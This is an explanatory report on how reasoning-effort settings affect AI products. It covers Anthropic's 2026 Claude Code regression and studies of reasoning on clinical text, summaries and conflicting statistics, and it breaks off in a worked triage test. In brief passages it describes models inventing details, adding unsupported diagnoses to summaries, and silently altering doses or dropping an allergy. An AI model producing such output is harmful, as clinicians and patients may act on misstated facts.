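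The Decoder doubted that the August slider would help people much, since most had ignored the earlier menu of models. It also suggested that choosing the right model had probably mattered more than choosing among five levels of reasoning. OpenAI's experience with free users supports the first point, since people who ignore a control get the default. Regular users with demanding work may still benefit from the slider, because they can learn which of their tasks need a higher level.

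GPT-6 can also make waiting less of a burden by starting to answer while it is still thinking or using tools, then adding what it finds. This makes a high reasoning level more practical in a live conversation, though someone who acts on the opening lines may miss a later correction. The chat models are still changing quickly. In late November, Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* that a version of GPT-6.2 Sol was reaching ordinary chats, with better instruction following and web research.

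ChatGPT still makes some choices automatically. It can switch models for safety purposes on Plus and Pro. Since April 2026, it has also offered "Fast answers" to common factual questions when it has a high-confidence answer ready, unless the user turns the feature off. These answers take less work because they don't draw on past chats or memory.

Usage limits can also override a user's choice of model. On the $200 Pro plan, someone who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro gets GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The switch depends on that week's usage, not on the difficulty of the next request or the harm a mistake could do.

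Business customers still have a setting called "Higher intelligence", which lets ChatGPT reason automatically when a user has selected Instant. Two people who select Instant and ask the same question can therefore get different amounts of reasoning because one has a Business account and the other has Plus. A company that tests ChatGPT on a personal account before giving it to staff should repeat the test in its own workspace, with this setting on and off.

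## Claude Code's change of default effort

A vendor can reduce how much a model reasons for most of its users by changing one default. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort level in Claude Code, its programming agent, from high to medium. It restored the higher default after weeks of complaints.

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem dated April 23, the new default effort was one of three changes that made Claude Code worse. The others were a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning and an instruction to write less. The three changes also affected Anthropic's Cowork app and its toolkit for building agents, but not developers who called the models directly through the API.

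### Why Anthropic lowered the default

Claude Opus 4.6 launched in Claude Code in February with high effort as the default. Some users reported that it occasionally thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort performed slightly worse but was much faster on most tasks. It also avoided the very long waits and let subscribers do more before reaching their usage limits.

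Medium looks like a reasonable default on those results, but a slight average loss can mean a large loss for some users. Suppose that 90% of tasks are easy and succeed 95% of the time at either effort level, while success on the hard 10% falls from 60% to 40% at medium. The average drops only from 91.5% to 89.5%, but someone who works entirely on hard tasks loses a third of their successes. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't break down results by difficulty, so the real loss on hard tasks is unknown.

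Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and an effort selector, and brought back the keyword "ultrathink", which requests more reasoning for a single turn. Most users still kept the effort level at medium.

Some users who kept the new default may have been happy with it, but others didn't know about it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, discussed the change on the forum Hacker News under the username bcherny. One person replied that they had learned of the new default only when output quality "nosedived", and that they lost about a day of work as a result. The number of people who keep a default is therefore poor evidence that they prefer it.

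Anthropic eventually called the change "the wrong tradeoff", after users said they would rather start with high effort and lower it for simple tasks. The postmortem dates the reversal to April 7, but the release notes show that it happened in two steps. On April 7, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), high became the default for Team and Enterprise plans, API-key users and customers of three cloud services. Pro and Max subscribers got the same default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on April 22 (Anthropic, 2026).

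Users who moved to Opus 4.7 after its release on April 16 got more reasoning sooner. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* explains that the model's default effort was xhigh, including for existing users who had never chosen a level.

### The lost reasoning

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so its reasons for earlier edits remain available. Anthropic's servers delete their cached copy of that history after a period of inactivity, so the next message takes longer to process and costs more.

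On March 26, Anthropic tried to reduce that cost for sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made it delete all but the most recent block of reasoning on every later turn too.

Suppose a developer returns from lunch and asks Claude to tidy a payment module. Claude works out that it must keep one old function because a mobile app still calls it. A few messages later, the bug has removed that reasoning. Claude can still see that it kept the function, but not why, so it may delete the function.

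Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The repeated deletions also prevented the servers from reusing their cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

Raising the effort level did not protect against this, because Claude Code could discard the extra reasoning too. This may explain why a research manager at Microsoft, quoted in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), still found Claude Code "extremely sloppy" after setting effort to max.

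The programmer Willison (2026) routinely uses idle sessions, which Anthropic described as a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, he wrote that he had 11 of them open at the time and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

### The length instruction

Opus 4.7 tended to write more than Opus 4.6. When Anthropic released the new model on April 16, it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality.

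During its investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. It did not name the evaluation or give its size, so the figure is a poor guide to how much the instruction affected any particular user.

Anthropic didn't explain the drop either, but it noted that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems. Lei and colleagues found that models do some of their reasoning in visible text, so a 25-word limit may have cut part of that reasoning, even for users at xhigh effort.

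### Why the changes were hard to tell apart

Each change affected different people at different times:

| Dates in 2026 | Medium default | Lost reasoning | Length instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | Users who kept the default | – | – |
| March 26 to April 6 | Users who kept the default | Sessions idle for over an hour | – |
| April 7 to 9 | Pro and Max users who kept the default | Sessions idle for over an hour | – |
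| April 10 to 15 | Pro and Max users who kept the default | – | – |
| April 16 to 19 | The same users, if still on a 4.6 model | – | All users |
| April 20 to 21 | The same users, if still on a 4.6 model | – | – |

Two developers comparing notes in early April could have disagreed about whether Claude Code had changed. One who always set effort to high and finished each session in one sitting would have seen no change until April 16. For another, who had a Max plan, kept the default effort and left sessions open over lunch, Claude Code may have gotten worse on March 4 and again on March 26, then partly recovered on April 10.

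Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Its staff often used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, not the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One changed how Anthropic's internal servers queued messages, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed thinking. The second change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public versions. The bug also passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

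Anthropic's tests detected a loss from medium effort before the change, but Anthropic thought the loss was small enough to accept. Internal evaluations and staff use did fail to catch the other two issues, the bug and the length instruction. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* incorrectly states that they failed to catch all three.

### What the session logs can establish

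The best-known evidence from users is an analysis by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. It covered 6,852 session files, with 17,871 blocks of thinking and 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that from late February into early March, Claude went from reading several files before an edit to preparing less. It also made more mistakes, and users had to intervene more.

She also estimated that the median length of Claude's thinking fell from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February, a drop of about 67%, and was about 600 from March 12. Most of the decline came before the default changed on March 4, so the lower default can't have caused that part. In his reply, Cherny pointed to adaptive thinking, which Claude Code had adopted with Opus 4.6 on February 9, the day after Laurenzo's baseline period ended.

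Cherny also objected that Claude Code had started to hide thinking from users, so their saved transcripts no longer contained it. Laurenzo had partly accounted for this by estimating the length of hidden thinking from a signature stored with each block. In 7,146 blocks where she could see both the signature and the thinking, the two had a correlation of 0.97.

The logs are good evidence that Claude's behaviour changed in these sessions, and roughly when. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the effort level affects how many files Claude reads and how much it checks, so lower effort could explain the shift towards quicker edits. But logs alone can't show which change was responsible, or whether the tasks had become harder.

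InfoQ concludes that the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely match Anthropic's three causes. This overstates the match, because Nolan had already described Laurenzo's analysis on April 14, two days before the length instruction took effect.

Adaptive thinking may have been another cause, though Anthropic did not list it in the postmortem. According to Agent Hypervisor's blog post *Thinking Depth Regression*, Cherny reviewed five transcripts from a user who was already running at high effort. Claude wrote no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, such as a software version number, while turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking had allotted too little reasoning to the turns with invented details.

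Five transcripts from a dissatisfied user can't show how common this was, and the turns may have differed in other ways. In replies to a later post by Cherny, one user who had turned adaptive thinking off reported a huge improvement, while another saw similarly poor output. But if Cherny was right, restoring the high default would not have fully solved the problem.

### The dispute over disclosure

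Nolan's claim that Anthropic "quietly" made the changes is mostly unfair when applied to the default. In the March 4 release note, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 would default to medium effort for Max and Team subscribers and explained how to change the setting. The next day's version displayed the effort level on screen. Anthropic also says a dialog in Claude Code explained the reasons, and Cherny added that the dialog let users opt out.

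However, the release note called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" and did not mention that medium had performed slightly worse in tests. Users with hard tasks needed to know this to decide whether to opt out. Nolan reported in mid-April that people on Pro plans could not change the default in Cowork or the desktop app.

Critics had a stronger case about the system prompt. One commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that Anthropic should at least tell users when it changes the prompt, especially after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one.

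Anthropic was slow to acknowledge the problems, which caused further anger. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit". The head of technology at a software consultancy told LeadDev that the postmortem had come about seven weeks after the first change.

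Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. In Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), the company confirmed the lower default but denied that capacity was the reason. It later told Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure but maintained that the problems had specific technical causes.

The public evidence isn't enough to establish the motive for the change, but the vendor and its users have different incentives. On a flat-rate plan, the vendor pays much of the cost of extra reasoning, while the user has to deal with any wrong answers. The default that is best for the vendor may therefore use too little reasoning for a user with difficult work.

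### Safeguards and later defaults

Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers and announced several safeguards:

- More of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations on each model, and Anthropic will keep testing the effect of individual lines.
- New tools will make prompt changes easier to review, and changes meant for one model will apply only to that model.
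- Any change that could make Claude less capable will get a trial period, broader evaluations and a gradual release.
- Anthropic's automated code reviewer will see more of the surrounding code. With that context, Opus 4.7 found the lost-reasoning bug in a later test, while Opus 4.6 did not.
- Anthropic will explain product decisions through a new account on X and in threads on GitHub.

Broader evaluations would probably have caught the length instruction, since one eventually did. Wider use of the public version might still not have revealed the lost reasoning, because the display change hid the bug there too. It would have been more direct to resume idle sessions in a test and check whether the reasoning was still there. A gradual release of the new default might have brought complaints sooner, but Anthropic would still have had to decide how much performance to give up for speed.

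Medium effort is again the default for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*. The company reports that Opus 5.5 at medium does at least as well as Opus 5 at high on coding and knowledge work. This is a better justification than Anthropic had in March, when it lowered the effort without changing the model. But the comparison doesn't show that Opus 5.5 does as well at medium as at high, and Anthropic still recommends high for work such as fixing a bug in existing code.

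Some people who had already chosen a higher effort level also have to choose it again. Claude Code used to save one effort level for all models, and Opus 5.5 ignores that setting. A developer who switched to high after the trouble in March may therefore be back on medium after changing only the model.

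## Medical text, summaries and the weighing of evidence

Part of the reason programmers noticed that Claude Code had got worse is that bad code fails when someone runs it. A medical summary with the wrong dose still reads smoothly, and the next doctor may act on it without opening the full record.

### Step-by-step prompts on patient records

The largest study of reasoning on clinical text, *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), found that reasoning usually made models perform worse. It tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using text from health records, case reports and online consultations. The eight types of task included classifying notes, extracting named items, answering questions and summarising.

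Each model ran with two prompts, one asking for only the final answer and the other asking it to work step by step first. With the step-by-step prompt, 82 of the 95 models (86%) scored lower. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3, while no model gained more than 2.2 points. Direct answers also scored higher with four other pairs of prompts, tried on four models.

Wu and colleagues conclude that more capable models resist the harm better. This holds for the percentage of their score that models lost, but not for the number of points. The weakest fifth of models lost 9.9% of their score on average and the strongest fifth 5.8%. The published results work out to a loss of about 1.9 points for the weakest group and 2.4 for the strongest, so a hospital can't assume that a stronger model makes the prompt safe.

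The researchers had OpenAI's o3 look for errors in the reasoning of four models on three tasks, one about predicting deaths and two about diagnosis. It found false or unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's responses and in 23% to 28% of responses from the other three models. Omissions were rare except in Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained mainly to answer questions, which left out important facts in 88% of its responses. A clinician who checked a sample agreed with at least 97% of the errors o3 flagged. This shows that o3 raised few false alarms, but not how many errors o3 missed.

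One recurring mistake was treating a patient's past condition as current. Numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt", for platelet count, also appeared more often in reasoning that led to wrong answers. These are useful things for a reviewer to check. But the analysis covered only step-by-step responses, so it can't show that direct answers contain fewer such errors.

Some of the lost points may reflect formatting errors rather than medical ones, because a correct diagnosis in the wrong format can score the same as an incorrect one. For one analysis, the researchers kept only models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time with the step-by-step prompt, which implies that others often didn't.

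### Prompted reasoning and built-in thinking

A step-by-step prompt puts the working in the visible answer, while built-in thinking uses a separate trace that developers have trained the model to write. The full results from Wu and colleagues include the same Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, which makes it possible to compare the two:

| Average score | Direct prompt, thinking off | Direct prompt, thinking on | Step-by-step prompt, thinking off | Step-by-step prompt, thinking on |
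|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8 | 40.2 | 34.6 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3 | 41.0 | 32.8 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 38.0 | 40.1 |

With the direct prompt, built-in thinking raised the score of every Qwen3 model that the study tested both with and without it, by between 1.7 and about 6 points. Adding the step-by-step prompt then removed some or all of that gain. The study is therefore good evidence against using the prompt to ask a model to reason, but its data favour built-in thinking. A deployer who has moved from an older model to a reasoning model should check whether "think step by step" is still in the prompt.

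How much thinking helps also depends on training. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) found that thinking raised the score of Google's Gemma-4-31B by only 0.85 points on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations that graders score against written criteria. The gap grew to 9.61 points after separate thinking and non-thinking versions received further medical training. The same training changed the thinking model's scores on four multiple-choice tests by less than 0.3 points in either direction, so a hospital that compared models only on exam questions would have missed the improvement.

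### Medical exam questions

Exam questions give the relevant facts in a paragraph and have one right answer. Reasoning usually helps a little on them, though the best models have almost no room left to improve.

Antaki, Mikhail and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering*, used 260 questions from a set that is not publicly available, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training:

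| Right answers | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 95.4% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.7% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 82.3% | 83.1% |

GPT-5 answered four more of the 260 questions correctly at high effort than at low effort. Each setting ran only once, so luck could account for the difference. The smallest model gained 15 questions, most of them between low and medium effort. The table may also understate the value of reasoning because it omits minimal effort, which Antaki and colleagues dropped after it did worst for all three models in a trial on 26 questions.

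Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, gave GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking 193 questions from a British exam for physicians, three times each. Instant got 94.8% of its responses right and Thinking 97.2%. When the researchers took the majority result for each question, Thinking was right on six that Instant got wrong, and the reverse happened on one. That difference is too small to rule out chance.

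Instant more often misread the question or chose a familiar diagnosis over a likelier one, while a larger share of Thinking's 16 wrong responses contained a flawed chain of reasoning. There were too few errors to be confident in this difference, but it matters to students, who may learn the faulty explanation along with the wrong answer.

Larger gaps in the literature often come from comparing different models. In *Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions*, GPT-5 alone was right on 44 questions and GPT-4o alone on 7. GPT-5 is also newer and better in other ways, so the result is weak evidence about which mode to choose.

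### Triage and scans from real patients

In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 39,375 real cases from a Greek emergency department. The models had to assign each patient one of five levels of urgency, choose a clinic and predict whether the patient would be admitted.

The researchers measured agreement with the doctors by weighted kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for complete agreement. On urgency, GPT-5 Thinking scored 0.258 and GPT-5 Instant scored 0.176. Instant also recognised fewer than a quarter of the patients the doctors admitted. Thinking was clearly better, but neither was good enough to sort patients unsupervised. DeepSeek v3.1 and Gemini 2.5 both scored about 0.47, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice between GPT-5's modes.

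Kappa also doesn't show whether a model tends to rate patients as too urgent or not urgent enough. The version in this study penalises a two-level disagreement four times as heavily as a one-level one, but it penalises errors in both directions equally. A hospital would weight them by their harm. Nedos and colleagues don't make clear which way GPT-5 Thinking errs. In one passage they warn of a dangerous tendency to miss admissions, and in another they list it among the models with the most balanced errors.

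Other studies of real or realistic cases are less favourable to reasoning:

- In *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, which used recorded conversations from a Korean emergency department, o3 and DeepSeek R1 were slower and less accurate than simpler models.
- In *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models*, the larger Qwen3 model chose the right specialty 69.6% of the time in its non-thinking version and 66.7% in its thinking version. For the smaller one, the figures were 69.3% and 43.8%.
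- *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* compared o3 with GPT-4o on radiology. On teaching cases with selected images, o3 scored 1.14 and GPT-4o 0.81. On real clinical cases, the scores were 0.79 and 0.77.

These comparisons are all between separate models or separately trained versions, so none isolates the effect of a reasoning trace. The fall to 43.8% may come from a fault specific to that version, since it is so large and so unlike the bigger model's result. Still, a deployer who chose o3 for its lead on radiology teaching cases would have gained almost nothing in the clinic. Teaching cases include the images that matter, while in practice someone has to find them first, and reasoning can't supply a detail the model hasn't seen.

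### How a fluent summary adds or loses facts

Summarising differs from diagnosis because a good inference can be an error. Suppose that a patient's record says:

> Chest pain on arrival. Heart tests normal. Started omeprazole.

A model might summarise this as "Chest pain due to acid reflux, treated with omeprazole". But nobody recorded a diagnosis of reflux. The diagnosis may be true, since omeprazole reduces stomach acid, but doctors sometimes prescribe omeprazole to protect the stomach from another drug. The summary reads better than the record because it explains how the facts fit together. A later reader could take the diagnosis as settled and stop looking for the cause of the pain.

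A summary is faithful if its source supports everything in it. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) compared 12 ways of producing summaries on news, dialogue, scientific papers and other texts, none of them clinical. Nine used GPT-4.1, with either a plain prompt or one of eight reasoning strategies, such as planning first or revising a draft. The other three used the reasoning models o1, o3 and GPT-5 with the plain prompt.

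GPT-5 produced the most faithful summaries on average, but raising its reasoning effort from minimal to high lowered both automatic measures of faithfulness on three sets of texts. Similarity to human-written summaries stayed about the same. A deployer could therefore have good reason to choose a reasoning model for summaries and run it at low effort.

A second experiment, on Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave no clear direction. These are the results for scientific papers, where a higher score means a more faithful summary:

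| Thinking budget | AlignScore | SummaC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 0.878 | 0.483 |
| 256 tokens | 0.976 | 0.476 |
| 1,024 tokens | 0.747 | 0.532 |

The largest budget produces the worst score on one measure and the best on the other. Both measures are models that estimate whether a source supports a summary, and at least one of them must be misleading here. The decline in GPT-5's scores is more convincing because both measures show it, but human raters did not check it.

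When people did rate faithfulness, their scores differed from those of the usual AI judge. The judge gave five of the systems between 4.96 and 4.99 out of 5, while human ratings ranged from 3.98 to 4.42. The judge also scored a method that extracts key sentences before summarising slightly above GPT-5, but people rated GPT-5 well above that method.

One of the test documents explains how to cut vegetables into thin sticks. Pieces for cooking should be 2 to 3 inches long, and pieces to eat raw can be longer. A strategy that summarised the text in chunks and then merged the summaries gave 2 to 3 inches as the length for all pieces. The human-written summary also drops the condition, so a score based on similarity to it would not penalise the mistake. A summary of hospital instructions could lose a condition such as "only if blood pressure stays above 100" in the same way.

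### Impossible statistics among several sources

Doctors and health officials also use models to combine sources that disagree. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether models discount a source whose figures can't be right. Each prompt contained a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of customer retention, advertising returns or disease prevalence. The model had to settle on one number.

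In some versions, an analyst described a sound method but reported an impossible result. For example, the analyst put retention at 75%, based on 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample of that size gives

$$0.75 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{2400}} \approx 0.75 \pm 0.017$$

or about 73.3% to 76.7%. The reported interval is more than 50 times too narrow. To measure how far the analyst moved the model, Pradhan and Goley calculated

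$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

Here *a* is the analyst's figure, *c* is the average of the other sources and $\hat{y}$ is the model's final figure. If the other sources average 82%, the analyst gives 49% and the model answers 55%, the index is 27/33, or 0.82, which means the model's answer is 82% of the way from the other sources' average to the analyst's figure.

Adding valid statistics to the description of the method increased the analyst's influence, and adding impossible ones increased it about 74% as much. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-32B ran with thinking on and off. The paper reports that in both modes, the index for impossible statistics was within 0.03 of the index for valid ones. The gap may be a little larger, since another table lists Sonnet 4.5 at 0.64 and 0.72. Either way, turning thinking on did not make the models noticeably better at rejecting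 bad figures.

When they had to review the analyst's claim on its own, all six models in the study caught the narrow interval at least 95% of the time. But in the group chat, Sonnet 4.5 questioned it in only 29% of its reasoning traces and Opus 4.5 in 15%. Even when they questioned it, they often relied on the analyst. In one trace, Sonnet called the interval suspicious but still gave the analyst significant weight.

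The public-health version was harder. The analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between virus levels in wastewater and cases at clinics, although both measurements are too noisy for a correlation much above 0.75. Most of the models noticed the problem when they reviewed the claim alone, but they questioned it in only 1% to 6% of the traces from group chats.

A general request to think critically had no meaningful effect. Pradhan and Goley also tried telling the models to check whether each source's numbers were consistent, and concluded that this made them sceptical of everything. But in their figures for Opus 4.5, the instruction cut reliance on impossible statistics by 0.24 and on valid ones by only 0.05. Sonnet 4.5's reliance on valid figures fell about as much as its reliance on impossible ones, so a deployer would have to test the instruction on the model in use.

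The models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, which weakens the case for reviewing each source separately instead. Ordinary code is a better check for anything with a formula, such as the width of an interval.

More reasoning effort can also improve other parts of evidence work, such as suggesting references. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 suggested references for 1,000 papers, and checkers could verify more of those it suggested at high effort than at low effort. Part of the gain may come from the model suggesting famous papers more often, since these are easier to verify. Confirming that a reference exists also doesn't show that it supports the claim it is cited for.

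### An illustration: one discharge summary

A discharge summary tells a patient's own doctor what happened in hospital and what to do next. The patient below is invented, and the division of work is an illustration, not a tested clinical procedure. Her record contains these entries, among many others:

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Allergy list | Penicillin: anaphylaxis |
| Medicines at home, 3 May | Furosemide 40 mg once daily |
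| Ward order, 4 May | Furosemide 80 mg by injection once daily |
| Discharge order, 9 May | Furosemide 40 mg twice daily |
| Discharge order, 9 May | Amoxicillin 500 mg three times daily |

Furosemide removes excess fluid from the body. A model might write:

> She went home on furosemide 80 mg daily and a course of amoxicillin. She has a history of antibiotic intolerance.

The daily total for furosemide is right, because 40 mg twice is 80 mg. But the dosing instruction has changed, and she may now take 80 mg all at once. The last sentence is vaguer and much less alarming than the record. It omits that she once had a life-threatening reaction to a penicillin, the class of drugs that includes amoxicillin.

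Reasoning could help the model work out which of the three furosemide entries applies after discharge, by comparing dates and telling ward orders from discharge orders. It could also help the model connect the amoxicillin order with the allergy, although no entry mentions both. The model should alert the doctor to the conflict before the patient leaves. If it silently removes the amoxicillin or decides that the allergy is out of date, it has made a clinical decision that nobody asked for.

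The dose and the allergy must be copied exactly. *CuraView* (2026), which classifies errors in discharge summaries, places medication errors in its highest-risk group and gives the example of aspirin 81 mg rewritten as 325 mg. Thinking is a poor safeguard here because it made Qwen3 and Hunyuan worse at following exact-form constraints. It is safer to have the model pick the entry and ordinary code insert its text. For the dose, the model returns the label of the discharge order, and the program prints "Furosemide 40 mg twice daily" exactly as written. The allergy needs no selection, so the program can print the whole list in every summary.

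Copying keeps the dose from being changed, but the model can still choose the wrong entry. If it picks the ward order, the program will print the wrong dose. The summary should therefore show the date and type of each order beside it, so that a doctor can see the mistake. The model's stated confidence is not a good reason to skip this check, since models often state high confidence in wrong answers.

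The model can write the account of her stay in its own words, but this is where it is most likely to invent an explanation. *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (Landes, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links each sentence of a summary to the passages that support it. A reviewer can use these links to check "due to acid reflux" against the notes in seconds. The hospital could test the account at low reasoning effort first, because extra effort made GPT-5's summaries less faithful in Yuan and Zhang's tests.

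A final check has to look for omissions. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), models listed patients' current medicines from their records, and they left out medicines more often than they invented them. If a patient takes ten medicines and the model correctly lists only eight, a reviewer who checks only the listed medicines will find no errors. Code can catch the omission by comparing the summary with the discharge orders.

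Reasoning may also be useful for finding errors that code can't, such as a conclusion that contradicts the findings. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, reasoning models averaged 43% accuracy at detecting basic errors in reports, compared with 32% for the others. The two groups contained different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. A check with 43% accuracy can give a doctor extra warnings, but the doctor still has to read the summary.

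## A worked test for choosing a mode

Suppose a group of clinics receives 2,000 patient messages a week and wants a model to sort them into three queues (urgent, this week and routine) so that nurses can read the urgent ones first. The model can run with thinking off or at several effort levels. Published studies can show the clinics which mistakes to look for, but they have to test their own prompt and model to learn which setting makes the fewest.

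### Choosing and labelling the messages

The clinics start with 1,000 past messages, drawn at random to keep the usual mix of complaints, typing errors and asides. Invented messages may not resemble real ones, though they would be easier to collect. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, with 41 scenarios written by physicians. Colloquial language appeared in 59% of the real messages and 20% of the scenarios. Hazards were described in 8% of the real messages and 66% of the scenarios.

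Someone then has to decide the right queue for each message. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2026) reports that such messages have no accepted urgency scale outside emergency medicine, and that clinicians' ideas of "urgent" vary with their specialty, experience and location. The clinics therefore write their own definition, for example that a clinician should reply within an hour. Three clinicians label each message separately, the majority decides, and a senior colleague settles any three-way split. Basu and colleagues used a similar procedure. Their physicians' initial agreement on whether a message described a hazard was 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

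The clinicians finish labelling before the model runs, so they can't favour a mode. A program then compares the model's queue with theirs. If the model also wrote a note for the nurse, people would have to grade the notes in random order without seeing the reasoning trace. An AI grader would add its own randomness. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a grading model with a fixed version and settings gave a different verdict on about 5% of comparisons when it judged the same answers again.

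### Naming the setting in every request

The model version, prompt and output cap stay the same throughout the test. Every request also specifies the thinking mode and effort level, because the defaults differ between models. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) compared the documented defaults of several models in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna defaulted to medium effort, Claude Opus 4.8 to high effort with thinking off, and Claude Sonnet 5 to high effort with adaptive thinking. A clinic whose requests leave out the thinking mode could therefore turn thinking on without noticing when it switches from Opus 4.8 to Sonnet 5.

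The clinics test every level the model offers, including the top ones, where the gains can be uneven. *Exstill* (2026) cites a coding benchmark on which the open model GLM-5.3 scored 31.4% at high effort and 34.5% at max, using about one and a half times as many output tokens at max. Running the clinics' test three times at each of six settings (thinking off and five effort levels) takes 18,000 requests. At one or two cents each, the requests cost a few hundred dollars, probably much less than the clinicians' time.

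The calculations below compare thinking off with thinking on at one effort level, but the same method works for any two settings.

### Comparing a mode with itself

A message can go to the right queue on one run and the wrong one on the next, even if nothing has changed. Setting the temperature (how randomly a model picks its words) to zero doesn't fully prevent this. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of patient records, explains that cloud services spread requests over different hardware and that parallel arithmetic can round differently each time. If a rounding difference changes one early token, everything after it may change too.

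The clinics therefore run each mode twice on the same messages before they compare the modes. Suppose that 44 of 1,000 results change between right and wrong across two runs with thinking off, and 40 change across two runs with thinking on. Between one run of each mode, 70 results differ. To see how many of those 70 the mode explains, let *a* be the chance that a message comes out right with thinking off, and *b* the chance with thinking on. The chance that the two modes give different results is

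$$a(1-b) + b(1-a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[2a(1-a)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[2b(1-b)\bigr] + (a-b)^2$$

The first two terms on the right add up to the average of the two self-comparisons, 42 per 1,000 messages. The remaining 28 reflect a real difference between the modes. They could come from 28 messages on which thinking changes the result completely, or from 112 on which it raises or lowers the chance of success by 50 percentage points. If the total had been 42 instead of 70, the two modes would have differed no more often than two runs of the same mode do on average.

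*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports that 221 of 4,114 results (5.4%) changed between two runs of the same set-up, with 0 to 32 changes per model. The paper warns that two runs give only a rough estimate of this noise, because a temporary problem with the service during one of them would look the same as ordinary randomness.

Moon's main experiment also compared a setting with itself, and the result is a warning about the order of requests. Moon gave Sonnet 5 each of 30 contest problems ten times, five with high effort named in the request and five with no level named. High is the default, and Anthropic describes naming the default as equivalent to leaving it out, so the results should have matched. Accuracy was similar, at 139 and 137 right answers out of 150, but the requests that named high effort cost 15% more on average, and the statistical interval for the difference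 excluded zero. In every pair, the request that named high effort entered the queue first, so short-term conditions on the service might explain the gap, though it could also be luck. The clinics can avoid the ordering problem by sending the two modes' requests in random order.

Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary, but they don't add new messages to the test. Moon's 150 responses covered only 30 problems, so the analysis averaged the five responses to each problem before comparing the two settings. The clinics should likewise average their three runs for each message. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) instead took a majority vote over three runs, which is a fair test only if the deployed product will also use a majority vote.

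### The paired comparison

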